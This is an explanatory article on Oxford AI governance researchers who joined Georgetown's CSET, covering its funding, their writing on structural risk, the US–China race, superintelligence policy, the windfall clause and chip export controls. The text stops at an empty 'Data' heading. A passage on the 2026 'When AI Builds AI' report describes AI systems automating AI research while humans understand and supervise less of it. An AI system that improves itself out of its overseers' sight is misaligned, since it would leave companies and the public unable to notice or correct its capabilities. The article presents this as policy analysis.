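# Oxford AI governance researchers among the founding staff of Georgetown's CSET

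## How researchers from Oxford joined CSET at its founding

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, DC. Its staff study how new technologies, above all artificial intelligence (AI), affect national and international security, and they advise US policymakers. Georgetown opened it in January 2019 with $55 million from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. A few of its early staff, including Helen Toner, Carrick Flynn and Remco Zwetsloot, had worked, or were still working, with a small group of AI researchers at the University of Oxford.

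The Oxford group developed within the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which studied humanity's long-term prospects and was led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom until it closed in 2024. In 2018 FHI's AI policy researchers took the name Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In its annual report for that year, GovAI reported five full-time researchers and a network of research affiliates, who were not core staff and often had jobs elsewhere. By the end of 2019 it had seven core researchers and 16 affiliates and collaborators. GovAI later left the university and became an independent non-profit.

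Several of these researchers, and some of their donors, came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Anderson (2019) reported in *Georgetown launches think tank on security and emerging technology* that Open Philanthropy's money came mainly from the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The grantmaker, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, was interested in AI well before CSET existed. According to its *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, in 2016 its staff put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2036 at 10% or more, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. By the end of 2018 it had also awarded FHI £13.3 million, so it was already funding the Oxford researchers when it decided to fund CSET.

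### The 2019 grant

Luke Muehlhauser (2019), in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank*, announced the grant on 28 February 2019, having investigated it for Open Philanthropy. The $55 million covered five years. It was the largest grant the organisation had yet made, as Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, noted that July. (Their podcast belongs to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group that Open Philanthropy also funds, so Toner was talking to a friendly interviewer.)

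Open Philanthropy explained its reasons for funding CSET in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019). If AI research kept moving quickly, it reasoned, people would ask governments to act increasingly often. Big funding decisions or new regulations could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that were hard to foresee in 2019. A donor could still pay for good advice, even with no obvious policy to campaign for. Open Philanthropy thought policymakers were short of such advice, particularly in national security, where it saw too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents.

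The other half of Open Philanthropy's case for CSET was its founding director, Jason Matheny. He had run the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Open Philanthropy asked people in defence, intelligence and policy about him and concluded that they respected him. It also believed he shared its interest in doing good cost-effectively, since he had spent years in global health and had co-founded New Harvest, a research institute for cellular agriculture.

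Open Philanthropy also listed its doubts. The benefits and risks of advanced AI were still speculative, so it might not yet be possible to give useful advice. By drawing attention to AI and security, the centre might do harm by prompting regulation too early. New organisations also run into unexpected trouble. On leadership, the funder wrote that it "would need to reconsider our support" for CSET and its plans if Matheny left.

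### Who counts as founding staff from Oxford

"Founding staff" here means people who joined CSET in its first months, according to CSET, its funder or a later employer. An Oxford alumnus normally holds an Oxford degree, but think tanks, including CSET on its website, also use "alumni" for former employees. The table counts only people with Oxford degrees as alumni, and also gives each person's tie to the Oxford group.

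| Person | Tie to FHI or GovAI | Oxford degree | First CSET role | Founding staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Worked at FHI before IARPA | No | Founding director | Yes |
| Helen Toner | GovAI research affiliate, in Beijing | No | Director of Strategy and Plans | Yes |
| Remco Zwetsloot | GovAI affiliate; doctoral scholar from 2019 | Yes, a master's | Research fellow | Yes, on a later employer's word |
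| Carrick Flynn | GovAI's founding assistant director | No | Research fellow | Probably; start date unclear |
| Roxanne Heston | Assisted GovAI's research | No | Research analyst | On staff in the first year |
| Michael Page | None in his CSET biography | No | Research fellow | Unclear |

Toner was clearly a founding member, since Open Philanthropy, CSET's funder, named her in its account of the founding team. Her Oxford tie was fairly light, though. She had been a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, then spent nine months in Beijing studying Chinese AI as a GovAI affiliate before joining CSET. CSET's *Helen Toner* lists qualifications from Melbourne and Georgetown only. Open Philanthropy arguably did more than Oxford to form her as an AI policy specialist. GovAI still counted her as one of its own for a while, and its report for 2019 listed her testimony on Chinese AI among its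 public engagements, although she was working at CSET by then.

Zwetsloot is the only one of the three who trained at Oxford, and he is also the one who stayed connected to it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the Washington think tank that hired him after CSET, described him in October 2021 as part of CSET's "founding team" and said he had spent three years there (CSIS, 2021). That would put his start in autumn 2018, a few months before the centre opened. CSIS may have rounded up, or he may have helped with the preparations. Toner told Wiblin in mid-2019 that she had spent six to nine months setting the centre up, so some people were probably at work before it opened in January.

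Zwetsloot wrote a syllabus on AI and international security for GovAI in 2018. GovAI welcomed him as a new doctoral scholar in 2019 and gave his affiliation as "GovAI & CSET" when it listed his publications that year. When he moved to CSIS, he was still a GovAI affiliate and still finishing his Oxford doctorate. He held posts at both GovAI and CSET throughout his time at CSET, rather than leaving Oxford for Georgetown.

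Of the three, Flynn had held the most senior post in the Oxford group. According to CSET's *Carrick Flynn*, he was GovAI's founding assistant director before he became a research fellow at Georgetown. He worked at Oxford but earned his degrees at the University of Oregon and Yale Law School. His CSET biography gives no start date, and the roster that lists him is from 2020, which makes him early staff but does not quite prove that he arrived in the first months.

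Matheny's link to Oxford is older. He worked at FHI before IARPA, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a recommendation for donors by the charity Founders Pledge. His CSET biography mentions only "Oxford University" in a list of former employers. By 2019 he had come to CSET after holding a senior intelligence job, and Open Philanthropy was paying mainly for his standing in Washington.

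The two remaining cases, Roxanne Heston and Page, are borderline. According to her CSET page, Heston assisted research by GovAI, by Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, and by Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown academic on CSET's founding team. She was at CSET in 2019, when she wrote a paper with Zwetsloot. GovAI's list of that year's papers gives him a double affiliation and her only CSET's, which suggests that GovAI did not count her as a member. Page has a weaker link to Oxford. CSET lists his legal career and his time as a policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, but no Oxford post. He and Heston did move in the same circle, though, since both had commented on a draft of career advice that Flynn wrote in 2017.

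Open Philanthropy described seven members of the founding team besides Matheny, and only Toner had a tie to FHI or GovAI. Flynn and Zwetsloot are not on the list, but this proves little about when they joined, because the funder offered the seven as examples and pointed to "other founding team members" elsewhere. Most of the other six it chose to highlight had worked in government. William Hannas had been a senior China analyst at the CIA, and Dewey Murdick had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. Jamie Baker had been chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, and Michael Sulmeyer had run cyber policy planning at the Pentagon. Buchanan taught at Georgetown, and Tessa Baker had been a consultant to government agencies.

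People with a tie to FHI or GovAI were still a small minority the following year. LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*, an entry in a database of links between influential people and organisations, preserves a copy of CSET's team page from about mid-2020. The page lists 57 current staff and fellows, of whom four (7%) mention GovAI in their biographies: Toner, Flynn, Zwetsloot and Heston. The group was small, although it included the director of strategy, and counting Matheny for his years at FHI would bring the total to five.

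An Oxford degree is a poor test of whether someone came to CSET from Oxford's AI governance groups. Sulmeyer had an Oxford doctorate, and Tarun Chhabra, a senior fellow who had served on the National Security Council staff, had an Oxford master's, but neither man's biography includes any work with FHI or GovAI. Counting degree-holders would include both men but omit Flynn and Toner. Jeff Ding, by contrast, led GovAI's work on China while he was a non-resident fellow at CSET, and Ashwin Acharya, a visiting researcher at CSET, left to become a research scholar at Oxford.

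### Why researchers moved towards Washington

Flynn had developed a general argument for moves like this before CSET existed. In September 2017 he was FHI's main recruiter and managed its AI strategy programme. He had joined about two years earlier as a temporary office manager on a three-week contract. His advice to effective altruists who wanted to work on AI was mostly discouraging in the short run.

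He thought the field was stuck on questions too tangled for ordinary research, such as how arms races over AI might start or how countries could come to trust one another. Someone had to break these into questions that other people could study, work he called "disentanglement research". He admitted that he was bad at it and thought very few people were good at it. Until they made progress, he thought, concrete policy work mostly had to wait, because early mistakes, such as starting an arms race, are hard to undo. He could think of only three or perhaps four recommendations he could safely make to governments, including funding safety research and avoiding arms races.

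Flynn told other talented people to build up skills in the meantime and get into positions of influence, especially in the US federal government, so that they could act quickly once the direction was clear. He listed think tanks among the useful places, and knowledge of Chinese politics and of China's machine learning researchers among the kinds of expertise in short supply.

One reader, who worked in the Washington policy world, objected to waiting. Officials there were already starting to pay attention to AI, the reader argued, and if careful people held back, others would write the policies and gain the reputation and influence that come with being early. In hindsight, CSET seems to have followed that reader's reasoning, since it began advising policymakers while Flynn's hard questions were still unresolved. Flynn later withdrew his endorsement of the 2017 advice. The advice is good evidence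 of how people at FHI were thinking about careers at the time, but not of why Flynn joined CSET.

Explaining her choice in the interview with Wiblin, Toner said she had been interested for some years in AI and national security, which seemed to her more concrete and tractable than AI policy at large. She was in China, in "learn and explore mode", when she heard of the opening. CSET recruited her to help build the organisation, according to the careers guide *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation*. She said the centre existed because people in Washington wanted reliable information about AI, Matheny was available, and Georgetown was willing to house it. She described GovAI as working on somewhat bigger and more global questions, while CSET looked at what US officials should do. CSET also aimed to train people who would go on to government jobs, which is close to what Flynn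 had recommended.

Open Philanthropy, the funder, saw a similar division of labour. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, Muehlhauser listed GovAI under research into which goals are worth pursuing and under finding and training talented people, and CSET under advice to governments. He also acknowledged that for many policies, including tighter regulation, Open Philanthropy could not tell whether success would make the world safer or more dangerous, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". Flynn had given much the same reason for holding back in 2017, and Muehlhauser was among those who commented on his draft.

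### Matheny's departure and the later grants

The reservation about Matheny was tested in 2021. That January, Open Philanthropy recommended another $8 million for CSET and still named him as its leader. By 9 March he had joined the Biden administration, according to CSET's *OSTP Offering Glimpse Into Biden-Era Research Security Policy* (2021). FedScoop reported that he would hold three White House titles in technology and national security, and that Murdick, previously CSET's director of data science, had taken over as interim director.

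The big new grant came about five months later. CSET (2021) announced it on 25 August, by then with Murdick as director, and put the increase at $42 million and its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million. *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021), from the funder Good Ventures, lists a slightly lower figure of $38.92 million over three years. With the $55 million and the $8 million, that makes $101.92 million, so the total passes $100 million on either figure.

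Open Philanthropy committed more money after Matheny left. This was consistent with its promise, which was to reconsider its support, not to withdraw it, and it may well have reconsidered and liked what it saw. By August CSET had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced over 120 reports. Its new director, Murdick, had been on Open Philanthropy's list of founding team members in 2019. In an interview for The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, he called the first money "basically a risk" and the new grant "validation funding".

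## What they have said about the risks of AI

Zwetsloot, Toner and Flynn published their main arguments about AI risk between 2018 and 2020, around the time CSET was founded. No single document sets out what all three believe. They usually wrote with co-authors, many of them from the Oxford group, and each may not agree with every line of a joint paper. Most of these papers express the worry that competition will push sensible people into taking risks with AI that they would rather avoid.

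### Structural risk

In February 2019, a few weeks after CSET opened, *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that the usual way of sorting AI dangers was incomplete. Allan Dafoe was GovAI's director, and Zwetsloot was still a doctoral student at Yale. They published the piece in Lawfare, a website about law and national security, and thanked Flynn and Page, among others, for contributing to the ideas.

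Analysts at the time mostly divided the risks of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse means someone uses AI unethically, for example by faking videos to disrupt an election or turning drones into bombs. In an accident, the system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories useful, but objected that they cover only the last step before the harm. Policymakers who think this way will try to restrain the bad actor or improve the faulty machine, and may miss what happened earlier.

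A technology can also raise risk while it works as designed and nobody abuses it, because it changes people's incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this kind of danger structural. Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced governments to decide quickly whether to mobilise their armies fully or not at all, and this helped turn a largely defensive crisis into a general war. Replacing one decision-maker in such a situation may change little, since the successor faces the same pressures.

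Their main example for AI concerns nuclear weapons, and it works like this:

1. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to hit back after an attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability.
2. AI could help a state collect and process data so well that it can track a rival's submarines, missiles and command systems.
3. The rival then fears that a first strike could destroy the forces it needs for hitting back.
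4. In a crisis, waiting now looks dangerous, so even a state with purely defensive aims feels pressure to escalate first.
5. A war could follow in which no AI system malfunctions, nobody misuses one, and perhaps nobody uses an AI weapon at all.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe said it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was. They also described a case that had already happened, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018, which was partly a result of career and market pressure. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking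 of cutting the project.

The category of structural risk may be too wide to guide policy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include nuclear escalation, cyberattacks, monopolies, job losses and the erosion of privacy, and no single policy addresses all of these. Most disasters also involve some mixture of malice, incompetence and bad incentives. The Uber engineers, for example, could have left the brake on despite their incentives. It isn't clear how much of the blame must fall on incentives before a risk counts as structural.

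The article's partial answer is to ask whether the risk would fall much if one person or organisation behaved better. If it would, the article recommends working on that agent. If it wouldn't, the article recommends looking for something that changes many people's behaviour together, such as regulation and legal liability within a country, or shared norms and institutions between countries. It acknowledges that the international version is hard, because states need to agree on the problem and on where to draw lines, and then to monitor those lines and punish violations. It cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol as evidence that rivals sometimes manage this.

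This seems to make the category useful, but only barely. The test helps a policymaker decide whether to act alone or with others, but not which of two treaties to choose. The article made similarly general recommendations, which were to bring social scientists and historians into AI policy and to spend more time on collective norms and institutions.

The idea spread anyway. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, drew many of its points from a talk by Zwetsloot. By 2026 the same reasoning was appearing in arguments about AI systems that help build their successors. In *When AI Builds AI*, a 2026 CSET workshop report, Toner, Beers and colleagues expect competitive pressure to make companies automate their research as fast as they can, even if the companies dislike the effects. This is a structural argument in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's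 sense, because one cautious company could not change the outcome by holding back.

### Racing China, and why superiority is not safety

Zwetsloot and Toner wrote about competitive pressure before CSET opened. In November 2018, they and Jeffrey Ding reviewed *AI Superpowers*, by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, for *Foreign Affairs*. Talk of an "AI arms race" between the United States and China had become common by then. Their review, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, counted fewer than 300 Google results for the phrase before 2016 and more than 50,000 at the time of writing. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had predicted that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030.

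They argued first that the evidence for a Chinese advantage was weaker than it looked. Lee thought the hard research behind modern AI was mostly finished, so the advantage would go to countries with many ambitious entrepreneurs and a lot of data. The reviewers replied that deep learning, the technique behind most recent progress, had advanced through a long series of small and medium-sized innovations, and that these were continuing. Fundamental research therefore still mattered, and Lee conceded that the United States was well ahead in it.

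They accepted that China had more data but doubted that it would help as much as Lee thought. A data set is mostly useful for questions about the subject it covers. Records of what Chinese consumers read will help a company predict what they will read next, but probably won't affect the military balance much. The reviewers also thought Lee was too impressed by state spending. China's $150 billion semiconductor fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while South Korea's Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its semiconductor business in 2017 alone.

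Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding also argued that exaggerating China's lead is itself dangerous. A government that believes it is losing may deploy accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous capabilities unintentionally, and end up less secure. They opposed a return to a Cold War mindset based on "fear and speculation", but they did not want the United States to stop competing, and they supported funding for basic research and action against illicit technology transfer.

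Richard Danzig, the former Secretary of the Navy whose research Heston had assisted, made a related argument about military technology in *Technology Roulette* (2018), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. Armed forces seek superiority largely because it deters enemies, but deterrence only works on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it doesn't prevent accidents. Danzig expected complex and opaque new technologies to produce accidents and other unplanned effects. He also expected other countries to copy each innovation quickly, often with lower safety standards. Progress towards superiority would therefore tend to increase the risk of losing control. He thought that keeping "humans in the loop", the usual reassurance, offered a small and shrinking benefit.

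Open Philanthropy endorsed this view when explaining its grant to CSET. It worried about arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a state attacks because it fears losing its weapons, much as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's nuclear example. CSET staff reviewed the grant page before publication, so the centre's leaders presumably had no serious objection to it, but it doesn't necessarily reflect what each researcher believed.

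A serious reply from people who favour racing is that if the first country to build very powerful AI gains a decisive military advantage, losing to a hostile or careless rival might be worse than any accident the race causes. A government could then reasonably accept some extra accidents to stay ahead. According to a critical commentary in Fortune (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that the United States must slow China's development and win. The Trump administration titled its 2025 action plan "Winning the AI Race".

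Danzig's argument holds up fairly well against this, because he accepted the reasons for seeking superiority. He also wanted the United States to pursue agreed reporting systems, common contingency plans and treaties with its opponents, since an accident in one country can harm another. A state can do much of that without giving up its lead. The main disagreement is over whether the AI race has a finish line. If it does, a small lead at the right moment could decide the outcome, which makes delays for safety very risky. *The Myth of the AI Race*, a later essay in Foreign Affairs, rejects the idea of a finish line and argues that neither country can achieve true dominance in technology.

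According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, CSET was among the organisations that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking as it set out to keep China behind, mainly by restricting its access to chips. CSET's blurb for an October 2025 interview with Toner describes the US and China as "in a close race for AI supremacy". This doesn't flatly contradict the 2018 article, which accepted some technology restrictions and wasn't written for CSET. But it suggests that advising a government on a rivalry without adding to it is hard.

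### Flynn's papers on very advanced AI

Flynn's co-authored papers concern a much more distant future. He, Bostrom and Dafoe began "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI" in 2016 and published it in 2020 as a book chapter, "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI". It considers machines that greatly outstrip human thinking and can do almost all human work, including scientific research. They assumed, without trying to show, that such machines were likely this century, and asked what good policy would then require.

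Because people disagree about politics, "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach" tries to avoid choosing one set of values. It describes how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever they are now. For example, someone who gives economic equality an importance of *X* today should give it an importance of *f*(*X*) under special circumstances *Y*, where *f* might add a fixed amount. The paper compares this to a "vector field", a map in which an arrow at each point gives a direction of movement.

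Someone who considers a basic income too expensive today could support it in a much richer world without changing their values, because it would take a much smaller share of resources. Paying $40,000 a year to each of 7.6 billion people would cost about $304 trillion. For that to be only 5% of world output, the world economy would have to be about $6 quadrillion a year, or 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, depending on how one measures it. That is roughly six doublings, which the paper suggests advanced AI might bring about quickly.

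The chapter also argues that developers who compete to reach superintelligence first may cut safety research and refuse to wait for tests. The resulting risk, which may include human extinction, would fall on everyone, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. Fairness therefore requires that she also share in the benefits if things go well.

Some of the chapter's recommendations conflict, which is probably its biggest weakness as a guide to action. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wanted to avoid unnecessary concentration of power, but they also wanted someone to be able to prevent a catastrophe by drastic means, which might include intensive global surveillance or a single world authority. A government able to do this would threaten the first goal. They could answer that they were offering criteria for judging proposals, and they acknowledged that concrete policies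 would need further work. But the chapter offers little help when the criteria conflict, which is when the hardest choices arise.

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) addresses the problem of sharing the benefits of AI. It proposes that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous. As a rough threshold for a "windfall", it suggests annual profits above 1% of gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. Flynn was one of six authors, so he may not have held every view in it.

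The idea is clever because of its timing. A company that signs early gives up very little, because it will probably never earn so much, and it gains goodwill among employees, customers and governments in the meantime. Signing becomes expensive once huge profits are in sight.

The authors sketched a payment schedule that works like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of profit. They applied it to an imaginary firm that earns $5 trillion before tax in 2060, when they assumed world output would be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

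| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Rate | Firm's profit in this slice | Firm owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The firm would give away just under 10% of its profits and keep about $4.5 trillion before tax. Each rate applies only to its own slice of profits, so the firm would never gain by holding its profits just below the 1% line. The schedule would have cost real companies almost nothing when the paper was written. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, so it would have owed nothing, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco had reached the second slice.

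Would a firm actually pay $488 billion when the time came? O'Keefe and colleagues took this worry seriously and went through several ways of escaping:

- **Moving profits to a subsidiary.** The contract could bind the parent company and count the profits of the whole group.
- **Paying shareholders first.** Companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their liabilities, and a binding clause would be a liability.
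- **Selling the valuable AI to a firm that hasn't signed.** The sale price would count as profit, so the clause would take its share of that as well. Selling for less than the AI is worth would leave the shareholders worse off.

They also thought that the promise could bind a firm under contract law, and that American corporate law would allow directors to make it. Courts in Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, require corporate gifts to be "reasonable" and use the tax-deduction limit of 10% of taxable income as a guide. The imaginary firm would owe just under that figure, at least before tax adjustments. A firm whose profits reached 10% of world output would owe about 18%, which is harder to defend as an ordinary gift. They answered that the promise has a low expected cost when directors sign it, since the firm will probably never have to pay.

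These replies deal fairly well with accounting tricks but less well with the power of a very rich company. A company earning more than 1% of the world's income might be able to lobby for a change in the law or fight a court case for decades, and O'Keefe and colleagues themselves worried about what such concentrated wealth would do to politics. The clause is therefore likely to be least reliable in the extreme cases it was designed for. They didn't claim to have closed every loophole, and wrote that they were "not very confident" that firms should adopt the clause, all things considered. They also saw that investors might prefer firms that had not signed, which would put the more public-spirited companies at a disadvantage. Paying in shares instead of cash might reduce that problem.

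### From brittle systems to AI that builds AI

In 2019, as CSET's first director, Matheny publicly emphasized much more immediate risks. He stressed that existing AI systems were brittle, meaning they can perform well in testing and then fail when conditions change or someone tampers with their inputs. Officials deciding whether to buy and use such systems could act on this warning without having an opinion about superintelligence.

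Toner worked on the same problem in CSET's early years. CSET lists a June 2020 article in which she and Jacob Steinhardt called machine learning "a risky choice" for high-stakes settings, and she later contributed to a series of introductory papers on AI safety. This work is consistent with the earlier warnings about racing, because a brittle system does more damage if a government deploys it in a hurry.

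By 2026 Toner was spending more of her time on a less familiar danger, the use of AI to speed up AI research itself. Companies were already doing this. *When AI Builds AI*, which she wrote on the subject with 13 others, came out of a closed workshop that CSET held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. One researcher at the workshop said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours.

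Toner and colleagues saw two main dangers. As AI systems do more of the research, people will understand and supervise less of it. And if progress speeds up, everyone from company executives to the public will have less time to notice new capabilities and respond to them. In the worst case, each improvement speeds up the next inside a company, with few visible effects outside until very powerful systems are already operating. They called this a possible source of "major strategic surprise".

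The participants disagreed about how likely that was, and the report describes several possible outcomes. In the explosive scenario, better AI speeds up research, which produces still better AI, until human involvement falls towards zero. The same loop could also fizzle out if each round of research improves AI too little to drive the next.

Another possibility rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about bottlenecks. Suppose AI does 80% of the work instantly, while people need as long as ever for the remaining 20%. Research then goes five times faster, and improving the automated part can't speed it up further. In an "expanding pie" version, progress also keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

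Sceptics can argue that companies are automating the easiest tasks first, those with clear instructions and easily checked results, so rapid progress now may only bring them to the next obstacle sooner. They can also argue that an AI that excels at AI research might still need a lot of new data before it could run a factory or develop a drug. Toner and her co-authors did not claim to refute this. They found that each side could explain away evidence that seemed to favour the other, so new data might not settle the argument in time. They still recommended preparing for the extreme case and collecting better information from the companies. That seems reasonable, since preparation is worthwhile even if the extreme case is fairly unlikely, but governments may have to act before anyone can show which side is right.

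CSET's *Letter from the Director* described the automation of AI research as largely absent from policy discussions. Then in July 2026, as Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) recount in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter warning that their companies were close to automating this research fully. They asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" it through international coordination. Saif Khan also co-wrote the CSET report. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn had listed a capacity to moderate the pace of development among their desiderata years earlier. By September, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) was assessing new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies.

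Toner's position is less clear than the joint report might suggest. In an interview for ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she discussed why AI progress might stay "jagged", with systems remaining very good at some things and poor at others. That fits the bottleneck scenarios better than the explosive one. Her policy advice has been less speculative. She testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025 about improving security and transparency around the most advanced American AI, and appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. In the summer of 2026, she argued in an op-ed that an AI-driven cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had exposed a major blind spot in AI policy. She also commented for a TIME article that August, *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself*.

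Zwetsloot and Flynn have said much less in public about AI risk lately. Zwetsloot's fullest statement is still his 2019 article with Dafoe, which predates the current generation of AI systems. Flynn gave his views most fully in the two papers he wrote with his Oxford colleagues. When he later ran for Congress, he campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics.

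## Their research at CSET on chips and skilled workers

At CSET, Flynn and Zwetsloot mostly studied what gives one country an advantage over another in AI, a more immediate question than superintelligence. AI systems need computer chips to run on, data to learn from and skilled people to build them. Flynn worked on chips and data, and Zwetsloot on people. Both wanted the United States to keep its lead, which conflicts a little with the warnings against an AI race.

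### Flynn's advice on export controls

In November 2018 the US Commerce Department announced it was considering new export controls on AI, meaning limits on selling certain goods or know-how abroad. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) advised the government to leave most AI exports unrestricted and focus on the machines that make advanced chips.

| Possible target | Flynn's judgement | Main reason |
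|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI software, untrained algorithms, most data sets | Ineffective and harmful | Companies already give much of this away online, and limits would hurt American research |
| Software, trained algorithms and data for sensitive uses | Useful, but existing rules cover them | Sellers also want to prevent copying |
| Chip-making machines | Highly effective | Few firms make them, nearly all in allied countries |
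| AI chips | Counterproductive without controls on the machines | China would make its own |

Flynn compared general-purpose AI software to a machine shop, where people make specialised tools. Google and Facebook gave their versions away, partly because outside programmers improved them for free, so the companies had no reason to help stop the software's spread. Flynn also feared that export controls would drive away foreign researchers, on whom American companies relied, because under the "deemed export" rule, sharing controlled technical information with a foreign colleague counts as an export even if both people are in California.

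Chip-making machines, by contrast, are large, rare and very hard to copy. Flynn put the American share of the market at 47%, Japan's at 30% and the Netherlands' at 17%. The Dutch company ASML made a few dozen advanced photolithography machines, which draw the circuits on a chip, each year and charged about $116 million for each.

Flynn based his warning about controlling chips alone on the TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When US controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, China used locally designed ones, and the TaihuLight was the world's fastest computer for two years. Chinese chip firms gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would otherwise have earned. Flynn suspected that a Chinese factory had made the replacements with imported American equipment, but he couldn't establish which factory. The case is suggestive, but a government will pay far more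 than a business would for one prestigious supercomputer, so it is weaker evidence of whether ordinary Chinese companies could replace foreign chips.

### Keeping China dependent

Two months later, Khan and Flynn (2020) turned this advice into a strategy in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands would stop selling China photolithography machines able to make transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller, a size first mass-produced in 2007. China would then have to keep importing advanced chips. Democracies would sell it these chips for peaceful commercial use but refuse them to its military and surveillance agencies.

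Chinese firms had 15.2% of the world's chip-making capacity, but only 3% when Khan and Flynn gave more weight to advanced chips. They calculated that the controls, if they worked, could cut these shares to 10.6% and 0.2%. They assumed that China would lose all its factories at 45 nanometres and below as the imported machines wore out. The calculation does not measure how likely the controls were to work.

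In Brookings TechStream, Flynn also argued for a two-part plan of narrow controls. According to CSET's summary, the plan would deny the Chinese government tools for "techno-authoritarianism" while preserving trade. It depended on allies, but CSET's *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* noted that the countries with controls on chip-making machines coordinated enforcement poorly and often granted licences for China.

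Khan and Flynn saw the strategy as a way to prevent an arms race. A government can't race to build a new weapon if it can neither make nor buy the chips for it. In Brookings' *Global China's Advanced Technology Ambitions* (2020), a podcast with Zwetsloot, Khan said that China's reliance on imported chips could "preempt arms races". Flynn told a Commerce Department advisory committee in July 2020 that an AI arms race would not serve the United States or global security, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Limit China's Access to Semiconductor Equipment Through Stricter Export Controls* (2020).

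China's leaders would have to let their rivals control a vital part of their armed forces' equipment. They would probably see that as a threat, and Zwetsloot and Toner had warned in 2018 about the fear of falling behind. Khan and Flynn could reply that China was already aiming to become independent in chips by 2030, so the motive existed without any new controls. The strategy could still make China more determined to race, even while reducing its ability to do so. Whether it reduces the danger depends largely on how long China is unable to obtain the machines.

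### GovAI's doubts

Flynn's former colleagues at Oxford had sounded much more sceptical. In *Export Controls in the Age of AI*, Leung, Fischer and Dafoe (2019) called export controls at best "one tool in the policymakers' toolbox, and a niche one at that". They argued that controls work when the countries imposing them dominate the market and the product is easy to track. AI software meets neither condition. Controls had already failed to stop the spread of encryption software, which also travels easily over the internet.

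They added that controls can cripple the industry they are supposed to protect. Their example was a 1999 law that restricted exports of communications satellites and their parts. They said it contributed to a fall in the American share of the satellite components market from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 1999. But most of that fall must have come before the law could have had much effect, which weakens the example.

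Leung and her co-authors made one exception, for the equipment and expertise behind AI chips, where they thought a few democracies could plausibly make controls work. Flynn's main recommendation, published six months later, was the same. He also shared their dislike of controls on software and of measures that drive out foreign researchers. Leung and her co-authors thanked Flynn and Zwetsloot for comments, and Flynn thanked Leung in his brief.

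Their main disagreement is over how controls would affect relations with China. Leung, Fischer and Dafoe feared that exclusionary policies would stoke hostility and help divide the world into rival economic blocs. They wanted Washington to focus on education, immigration and a persuasive global vision for AI, and perhaps to cooperate with China on safety. Flynn expected narrow controls to give democracies influence over China while most trade continued. His view depends on Washington keeping the controls narrow once they are in place, which would be hard for a government in a rivalry.

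### Data

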